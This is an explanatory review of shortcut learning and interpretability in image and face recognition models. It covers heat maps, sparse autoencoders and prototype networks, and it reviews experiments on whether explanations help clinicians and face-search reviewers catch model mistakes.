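Testing at other hospitals therefore showed that something was wrong, and inspection identified the problem. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such testing could still miss a shortcut. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, and these networks scored about 0.95 or higher even at new hospitals. If more of the COVID-19 patients were men at both the old and the new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the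 test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

### The tank story

The best-known military example is probably fiction. An army supposedly trained a network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on when it happened, whose tanks they were, and whether the cue was clouds, shadows, the time of day or film processing.

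The tank story probably began at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk on detecting tanks, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A team working on tank recognition for the US Army at about that time considered image processing that removes differences in overall brightness. Nobody seems to have shown that Fredkin was right, so although vision models do learn shortcuts, the story is not evidence that a military system ever did.

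### Shortcuts in current models

Training on far more images hasn't solved the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied foundation models, which developers train on large collections and then reuse for many tasks. A shortcut in such a model can affect every system built on it. The team built a COVID-19 classifier on a medical foundation model. It was 88.6 per cent accurate overall, but on images from one of the two sources it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the negative cases.

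To find out why, the team used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model rate them as similar. Text printed on both X-rays was responsible. CLIP, a general-purpose model, also relied on text. Its accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when the team added a logo to every picture. Breaking down the COVID-19 results by source had already exposed the high error rate, but that required knowing where each image came from, which the similarity method did not.

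The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied also occur naturally. Photographs of football are usually taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land, and the team found that networks use such camera traces as shortcuts. Police custody photographs and stills from shop cameras also differ in camera and compression. The team tested general-purpose networks, so it is still unclear how much these traces affect face recognition scores.

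Face networks avoid the common shortcut of relying on background, because developers usually train them on tightly cropped faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that face networks clearly outperformed general-purpose models, but that their accuracy often dropped sharply when the images included background. The general-purpose models benefited from seeing hair, ears and shoulders. Cropping doesn't remove every misleading cue. Sarridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* that hair, cosmetics, age and the conditions of the photograph tend to be correlated in face datasets, so a network can easily use one in place of another.

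In satellite images, a model can use an object's surroundings as a shortcut to classifying it. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that neighbouring objects usually belong to the same class. A model that relies on the surrounding street will therefore often be right about a building's damage, but it may misclassify an intact house in a ruined street. Tests can hide this problem if the test buildings are close to the training buildings. Object detectors for aerial images also lose accuracy in new regions, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), and existing benchmarks can't isolate the cause because the places in them differ in too many ways at once.

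Vision-language models, which can describe images or answer questions about them, have similar faults. They sometimes report objects that aren't there, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to objects and backgrounds that often appeared together in training. Most methods for finding shortcuts look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined task. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that these methods don't cover cases where there is no clear way to score performance.

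An attacker can also make a model give the wrong answer by slightly changing an image. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) covers such attacks and the defences against them.

### Do shortcuts justify an interpretability requirement?

The argument for requiring interpretability is that a good score may depend on a shortcut that the score alone can't reveal, so someone should understand the model before the police or an army uses it. The X-ray cases weaken this argument, because testing at other hospitals exposed the problem in both the COVID-19 and the pneumonia studies. A developer who had run that test could have withdrawn the model without learning about the letters on the X-rays. The equivalent test for the shop thief search would use stills from real shop cameras.

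Nobody can test every condition in advance. Even ten known conditions with five settings each would give nearly ten million combinations, and testers can overlook others. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple system for spotting manufacturing defects, which missed 4 per cent of defective products. After they switched to a better method of resizing the images, it missed 26 per cent, because it had relied on fine detail that the new method smoothed away. Few testers would have thought to check whether better resizing made the system worse.

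Under present conditions, testers do not need to try every combination, because a large random sample of real cases will include the common ones in the right proportions. This no longer holds when a police force buys new cameras or an army moves to a country from which it has no images yet.

Inspection can help here because it may reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in an extreme case, such as the tag on the horse photographs, an explanation of a single image can be enough. But people who were looking for such faults still missed the padding shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet experiments showed that the model was affected by bias in its data. A compression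 trace can cover the whole image, so a map of important regions may not reveal it. There are also doubts about how faithful heat maps are.

The inspector must also recognise a shortcut on seeing it. A source tag is easy to recognise because it obviously has nothing to do with horses, but a heat map showing that a face network responded to the area around the eyes doesn't reveal whether the network used their shape or the make-up on them. Even if the inspector's diagnosis is correct, the error rate has to come from testing.

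Another option is to examine the data before anyone relies on a model trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to predict the diagnosis. The networks found both shortcuts in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method doesn't require access to the final model, but each network finds only the kind of shortcut it was built to find.

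The cases support requiring independent testers both to inspect a model and to try it on data from elsewhere, but they don't support banning every model that nobody fully understands. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that producing a heat map doesn't require understanding individual neurons, and nobody in these studies had a complete account of a deep network. The studies' most convincing evidence came from editing an image and watching the output change. Testers can do that even with a sealed program like those vendors send to NIST, although many heat map methods need access to the weights.

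Developers can also reduce some shortcuts without tracing the mechanism behind them. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training made a network much less sensitive to compression and camera traces. But it would take mechanistic understanding, rather than any of these measures, to rule out a shortcut that works at every test site, doesn't show up on a heat map and fails only when conditions change.

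## How far can a vision model's workings be understood?

Researchers have tried to make vision models understandable by drawing heat maps, by examining the parts of trained networks, and by building networks whose steps people can read. Most of this work concerns networks that name the objects in photographs. Work on face recognition networks started later, and there is much less of it.

### How software draws a heat map

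A classifier gives each image a score for every category, say *S* for "horse". The simplest heat map shows the gradient of that score, which is how fast *S* would change if one pixel *x<sub>i</sub>* became very slightly brighter:

$$E_i=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The software works backwards through the network once to get the score's gradient at every pixel, then colours the pixels with the largest values. For a toy model with two inputs, *S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is the two weights, so the map describes the whole model. For a deep network, the map describes only how the score responds to tiny changes to one image. If a horse in the image is so obvious that the "horse" score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero on the horse itself.

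Integrated gradients, a popular alternative, avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline image *b*, often plain black, changes it in small steps into the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$E_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Guided backpropagation produces sharp images by discarding negative values as it works back through the network.

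A face matcher has no category called "same person", so software that draws a heat map of its decision has to use the gradient of the similarity score. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) questions whether a heat map is enough, because the decision also depends on a threshold that varies between applications. A map might show that the eyes contributed most to a score of 0.81, but it couldn't show why 0.81 counted as a match.

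### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A map can convincingly outline the horse without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains what the original network learned ought to change. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

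Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar pictures. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the category, became random almost as soon as the top layers did, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the map.

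Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to judge a heat map. Passing the tests is a minimal requirement, since it shows only that the map depends on the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. In its experiments, the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different, so the method can be useful for some tasks. But the paper concedes that nobody has a set of correct maps to compare with, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

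### What a heat map can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods with two attractive properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its pixel values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of each pixel, each pixel's value depends only on that pixel's own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, have both properties.

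A model with a single pixel shows why completeness can mislead. Suppose the score is 0.2 when the pixel is black and 0.6 at its actual brightness. Completeness requires the value assigned to the pixel to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, whether the score at that brightness is still rising, has levelled off, or has passed a peak and begun to fall. The value therefore doesn't show whether making the pixel brighter would raise the score.

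Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem extends to any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any way of reading the output of a complete and linear method, there are models for which the user does no better than guessing whether a small change in a feature would alter the score. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every such map is wrong. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients when the change is tiny. The team also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, including some image datasets. They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs. DeGrave's team did something similar when they swapped the letters on X-rays.

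*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about ranking correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels. Two face networks could be equally accurate although one relies more on the left eye and the other on the right. A faithful ranking has to differ between the networks. Any ranking used for both must misdescribe at least one of them, unless it leaves the eyes tied. A vendor that retrained its software might therefore have to explain the same match differently, even though the accuracy hadn't changed.

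In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully heat maps show which regions a face matcher relies on. They revealed a face bit by bit, starting with the regions the map rated most important, and tracked how quickly the similarity score rose. On one common benchmark, a fast method based on backpropagation scored 0.660 and random maps scored 0.658, where higher is better. The fast method beat random maps in the reverse test, which removes the important regions first (0.481 against 0.658, where lower is better). A slower method that hides parts of the face did much better on both tests, with 0.787 and 0.282, but had to run the network 2,260 times to draw one map. For some pairs of faces, even its scores were no better than chance.

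### From edges to a car

A perfect heat map would still show only where a network responded, and not what it computed there. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues tried to find out what individual units respond to, using a method they called Network Dissection. A unit here is one of the filtered images that a layer produces. The team collected photographs in which people had marked which pixels showed a lamp, grass, stripes and many other things. For each unit, they took the region *A* where it responded most strongly and measured its overlap with the region *C* that people had marked for each concept:

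$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

The team called a unit a lamp detector if its strongest responses overlapped enough with lamps. The required overlap was only 4 per cent, so the label could leave out most of what the unit did. Todorov and colleagues note that such methods typically require a list of concepts in advance, so they can't identify units that respond to anything not on the list.

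*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines how units work together in GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014. It traces circuits, its term for groups of units and the weights that connect them. Units in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles. The next few layers combine edges into lines and curves, and curves into circles and other shapes. By the middle of the network, some units respond to wheels, car windows or car bodies.

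All three feed into a unit that responds to cars. The weights that connect them form small grids with one number for each position, so a person can read them. Windows increase the car unit's response if they are in the upper part of its field and reduce it if they are in the lower part. Wheels do the reverse. A person can therefore predict that an upside-down car will produce a weaker response, and test this on a picture. This is mechanistic understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' sense.

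The next layer is harder to interpret because it has no dedicated car unit. The network spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mostly to dogs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *ESSI* (2026) describes polysemantic units as the usual case and interpretable ones, such as GoogLeNet's edge filters, as the exception.

### Are newer models easier to read?

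There was some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, since they have more units and might not need to use each one for several purposes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with more than 1,900 people. They picked 84 random units from each of nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a modern network with 89 million. The training sets contained between 1 million and 400 million images.

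Each participant saw images that made a unit respond strongly and others that made it respond weakly. They then had to pick which of two new photographs made the unit respond more strongly. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

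Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the networks, because the two test photographs were the most extreme in the collection. When the team chose slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, people's accuracy fell sharply. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to others. The study assumes that single units are the right thing to interpret, so it doesn't rule out that larger networks are interpretable in some other way.

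The participants did worse when the examples were feature visualisations, synthetic images that software makes by adjusting pixels until a unit responds as strongly as possible. With these images, their results on the slightly harder task were close to chance. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that the visualisations showed whatever picture the team chose, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. A vendor could do this to pass an inspection. The team also found that unmodified networks process visualisations differently from natural images, so a visualisation can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network.

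### Splitting a layer into features

If a network stores more features than it has units, each feature must share units with others. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains this idea, known as superposition, in which features correspond to directions across many units. Parde and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about face templates. Understanding the network then requires finding these directions.

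The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the outputs of one layer of the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as an encoder *E* and a decoder *D*:

$$z=E(h),\qquad \hat h=D(z)$$

Here *h* might be the 768 numbers that a layer produces for one patch of an image. The encoder converts them into a much longer list *z* of perhaps 12,000 numbers and sets all but a few dozen to zero. The decoder approximates *h* from those few, and training reduces the error. Researchers then look at the images for which a given number in *z* is high and try to name what those images have in common.

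Researchers first used sparse autoencoders mainly on language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that they also extract meaningful features from image models, and that researchers can use some of these features to steer an image generator.

How much of a vision model these features account for depends heavily on how one measures it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an autoencoder that left only 1.3 per cent of the variance in a layer unexplained. But 96.2 per cent of that variance lay along a single direction, because a few patches produced enormous numbers. Of the remaining 3.8 per cent, which carries the content of the image, the autoencoder missed

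$$\frac{1.31}{3.81}\approx 34\%$$

In a version of the model that didn't produce these enormous numbers, 43 per cent of the total was unexplained. The researchers also retrained the autoencoder on the same layer from a different random start, and only about 29 per cent of the features had a close match in the other run. Two experts could therefore inspect the same network and produce largely different lists of features.

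Another way to measure the gap is to replace parts of the network with the sparse features and see whether it still works. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of CLIP, the general-purpose model that relied on printed text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* In each of CLIP's 12 layers, attention moves information between patches of the image, and a block called an MLP transforms it. The team replaced only the MLPs.

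| What the team replaced in the CLIP model with larger patches | Accuracy on 100 object categories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% |
| MLPs in the last five layers | 80.4% |
| MLPs in all layers, only for the summary of the whole image | 80.9% |
| MLPs in all layers, for everything | 68.9% |

The sparse version works well near the output, but errors build up when it also handles the early processing of patches. A second CLIP model, which divides images into smaller patches, fell less, from 84.3 to 80.9 per cent.

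These accuracies are an upper limit on what anyone understands. The replacement has about 12,000 features in each layer, or nearly 150,000 in all, and nobody has named them all. Attention is no easier to interpret than before. No single figure can therefore accurately describe how much of a vision model's behaviour researchers can explain. They can imitate most of it with sparse features, but a person could describe far less of it in words.

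### Inside face recognition networks

Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) describe *FaceMINT* as the first study to use sparse autoencoders on face recognition. They split the 512-number templates of two networks into features, then searched about 17 million face images for the ones that activated each feature. They found features for infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, bald white men and caricatures, among others.

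To check their labels, the team asked 89 people to describe what the images had in common. Nearly everyone agreed about infants and caricatures, but only 25 per cent saw squinting, 19 per cent red cheeks and 17 per cent a large forehead. The team also edited baseball caps out of photographs. The cap feature fell from 1.52 to zero and almost no other features switched on or off, which is good evidence that the cap label is right.

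Most features had no such label. Some responded to very few images, often all of the same person. The researchers also examined features that responded to more than a tenth of the images, and saw no pattern in the overwhelming majority of them. They presented 16 named features from the two networks, while one of their autoencoders alone had 65,536 features.

Todorov and colleagues used a smaller set of 8,192 features and named them automatically, using CLIP to check each face against a description such as "bald person". The smaller set is easier to search but less accurate. The cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt templates averaged 0.77 to 0.83 for the four networks, so roughly a third of each template was missing. Rot and colleagues' larger autoencoders rebuilt templates almost perfectly, but used hundreds of features for each face, most of which nobody can interpret.

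Todorov and colleagues tested how much each feature affects face matching by shifting templates a long way along each feature in turn. They set the threshold to allow false matches in 1 per cent of comparisons. Before the shift, the networks missed between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent of genuine pairs, and the most disruptive feature raised this by only half a percentage point. That threshold is far too loose for searching a national database, and a stricter one might show larger effects. Still, the result suggests that no single feature decides whether two faces match. Knowing that a network has a feature for baldness therefore does little to explain why it put a particular man at the top of a list.

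This is also why circuits like the one for cars are of limited help here. A car has parts with names, but one man's template differs from his neighbour's in hundreds of small ways that people may not have words for.

### "This looks like that"

Rudin responds to these difficulties by proposing that we build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. The best-known example for images is ProtoPNet, which Rudin developed with Chen, Li and colleagues in 2019. It learns several prototypes for each category, such as ten for each bird species. Each prototype corresponds to a small patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.

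For a new photograph, the network measures the distance *d* between each prototype and the closest patch of the new image, then converts it into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the highest total. It can then display the patches that contributed most, beside the prototypes they matched. These matches are part of the sum that produced the output, not an explanation added afterwards.

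On a benchmark of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built on. The team reached 84.8 per cent accuracy by adding together the scores of several ProtoPNets. This supports Rudin's claim that interpretability need not greatly reduce accuracy, although a user of the combined model has several sets of prototypes to read.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a concept bottleneck model to predict 112 properties of a bird, such as wing colour, and then to predict the species from those properties alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and the species prediction changes accordingly. The model identified the species correctly 80.1 per cent of the time when the team trained both stages together and about 76 per cent when they trained them separately, compared with 82.5 per cent for an ordinary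 network on the same birds.

In both designs, the final sum is readable, but a deep network still computes the similarities and properties that go into it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that adding noise too faint for people to notice could make ProtoPNet match a bird's head to a patch that looks nothing like a head. They also showed that JPEG compression could change the similarities. A user who reads "this looks like that" will assume that people could see the resemblance, even though they may not be able to.

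Concepts can mislead in a similar way. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that a concept score can carry information about the answer beyond the concept itself. A score of 0.83 for "black wings" might give the second stage more information than whether the wings are black. This leakage could account for some of the accuracy that Koh and colleagues gained by training the stages together. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that networks didn't always predict a concept from the part of the image where it appears. Part of their evidence came from heat maps and shares the problems of that method.

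### Is there a readable face matcher?

ProtoPNet can't search a police gallery. Ozturk and colleagues point out that its prototypes belong to the categories in its training data, whereas a face search must handle people who were not in that data.

A concept bottleneck could handle new people, but it would need a great many concepts. Suppose a system described every face with 20 yes-or-no properties, each of which split the population exactly in half, independently of the others and without error. It could produce 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different descriptions. The Police National Database has 19 million custody images, so each description would fit about 18 of them on average. Real properties such as beards and baldness are correlated, split the population unevenly and change over time, so actual results would be far worse.

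The nearest thing to a readable face matcher is probably RRFNet, which Ozturk and colleagues built. An ordinary network computes a template from the whole face. RRFNet cuts the face into overlapping patches, computes a separate list of numbers *f* for each patch without seeing the others, and averages the lists. The cosine between two averages is then a sum over all pairs of patches:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^A}\;\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^B\cdot f_j^B}}$$

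Anyone can therefore calculate exactly how much each pair of patches added to the score. RRFNet's design also prevents the similarity for the mouth from depending on the rest of the face, as it could in xCos, an earlier design that reported similarities for separate regions.

Surprisingly, this does not reduce accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over seven one-to-one benchmarks for networks trained on the same 4 million images.

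| Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArcFace (ordinary network) | 95.1% |
| AdaFace (ordinary network) | 95.3% |
| BagNet-33 (older patch design) | 92.8% |
| RRFNet, 33 small patches | 95.0–95.2% |
| RRFNet, 5 large patches | 95.5–95.7% |

Rudin's claim holds up better for this task than most engineers would probably have expected, but the explanation gives little detail. The most accurate version uses five patches, each a quarter of the face image, and a deep network with 65 million weights produces the numbers for each patch. As with a heat map, an examiner would learn which patches mattered most but not what the network had responded to in them.

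The patches don't always correspond in the way a person would expect, either. Ozturk and colleagues checked where the best match for each small patch of one photograph lay in another photograph of the same person. It was in the same position only 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Changes of pose explain some of this, but the figure was below 50 per cent even on the benchmarks with mostly frontal faces, so a patch showing the nose often isn't matched to the nose in the other photograph.

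The benchmarks also don't show that RRFNet is accurate enough for police use. Each measures the share of correct answers over a few thousand pairs, which can't establish a false match rate of one in a million, let alone how often a search of millions of faces would return an innocent person. Ozturk and colleagues didn't test one-to-many searches. No published model seems to combine a readable decision process with proven accuracy in large face searches, so the "glass box" that Garrett and Rudin want for criminal cases isn't yet available for this task. A developer could measure RRFNet's accuracy in such searches by submitting it to NIST's one-to-many test.

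## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Many calls for explainable AI assume that people who see why a model gave an output will accept it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In a face search, the officer who looks through the candidate list would do this review.

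Experiments can test this assumption, but a rise in average accuracy doesn't confirm it. Suppose a model is right with probability *q*, and a person accepts its right outputs with probability *a* and its wrong outputs with probability *b*. The chance that the person decides correctly is

$$qa+(1-q)(1-b)$$

If an explanation only makes people more trusting, *a* and *b* both rise by some amount *d*, and accuracy changes by *d*(2*q* − 1). If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, raising both by 5 percentage points adds 4.5 points to accuracy, even though people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice, so greater trust alone could have produced the gain.

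### Birds, dogs and everyday objects

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM heat maps and three networks with more readable designs: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image; ProtoPNet; and ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype after another. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the one they thought was right. They were not shown the category names, so they had to use the explanations. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

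| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Picked the right one of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. On the four-way task, Grad-CAM gave the best result when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the right answer only 26.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The study had no group without explanations, because those people would have had no basis for their answers. It therefore can't show how much the explanations themselves increased trust.

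*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the prototypes' similarity scores and grouped them by category, which isn't how the models use them. This may well have put the prototype methods at a disadvantage. But Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree because the full version had overwhelmed people in trial runs, so even a faithful explanation can be too complicated to use.

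Participants wanted explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. The popularity of explanations is therefore poor evidence that they help.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a network's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw no explanation. Others also saw either a heat map or the three training photographs from the predicted category that were most similar by the network's measure. One type of heat map marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

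| What people saw besides the label and confidence score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map made by hiding parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignored the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures include many images that the team had altered to fool the network. The results for heat maps were better when the team left those out and weighted the rest to match how often easy and hard images occur. For everyday objects, people then scored 84.8 per cent without an explanation and up to 88.8 per cent with a heat map, compared with 80.8 per cent for the software alone. The map that ignored the classifier also helped, so some of the benefit probably came from pointing out the object rather than explaining the network. For dog breeds, the software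 alone scored 81.1 per cent. People with heat maps did worse than that, and people shown similar photographs did slightly better (82.9 per cent).

Similar photographs probably help because people can check them. Someone who knows nothing about lorikeets can see that the bird in the picture has different colours from three real ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research consistent with this, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A police operator already sees the candidate's photograph beside the probe, so a face search provides something like this explanation without anyone having to interpret the network.

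### Clinicians with a biased model

The best test of whether experts notice a model's shortcut comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

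| Advice | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The team estimated that heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would still do worse than with no AI.

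The heat maps highlighted obviously irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the model. Heat maps may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

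### Face matching with machine advice

A face recognition system's decision can change how people judge faces, even without an explanation. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Labelling a pair as already judged a match or a mismatch shifted the ratings, whether the judgement was attributed to a person or a computer. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger shift when masks made the faces harder to compare.

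Newer experiments confirm this and show the errors it can cause. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing a simulated system's verdict. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the system's own. Because of the system, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times, and a right answer to a wrong one 138 times in the 774 trials on which the system was wrong. On those trials, people switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, but only about 7 per cent of the time if they had called it definite.

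*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* likewise found that the average person with the system's advice did worse than the system alone. In a more skilled group, the person and the system together did better than either alone. Choosing reviewers for their ability may therefore matter more than explaining the output to them.

The similarity score is the simplest explanation of a match. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 75 people pairs of faces with a system's verdict on each, and for half of the pairs added the similarity as a percentage. Average accuracy was 1.1 points higher with the score. The gain came from pairs the system got right. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, although that difference could easily be due to chance. In another of the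 team's experiments, telling people that the system was 95 or 70 per cent accurate made no clear difference to their performance.

Kokje and colleagues report that two earlier studies found no overall gain from showing scores. In one of them, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people were less biased towards answering "match" when they saw a score instead of a verdict.

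There is one encouraging result for visual explanations of face matches. In *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023), people who saw how a network had related parts of the two faces scored substantially higher than people who used an ordinary face network. But the study had only 21 participants, and the groups used different networks. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) presents a method that maps similar and dissimilar regions separately, which might give a reviewer reasons to reject a match. The paper supports the method with example pictures and automatic measurements. These are weak evidence of usefulness, since Nguyen and colleagues found that three common automatic scores for heat maps had little or no relation to how well people performed when using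 the maps.

### Hiding the score

In the experiment closest to the search for the shop thief, Stewart and Kukucka (2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*) showed 149 people three candidates, all presumably innocent, alongside a real surveillance image of a suspect. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7 for similarity to the suspect, people rated the candidate with a score of 98 at 4.2 and the one with 84 at 3.2. However, the scores did not affect whom they identified. About three quarters of participants picked somebody, and they chose the high, middle and low scorers almost equally often.

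A criminal record had more effect. In a second task, the candidate who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes received 51 per cent of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the other candidates. The faces in this task were Black and those in the first were white, which may explain some of the difference.

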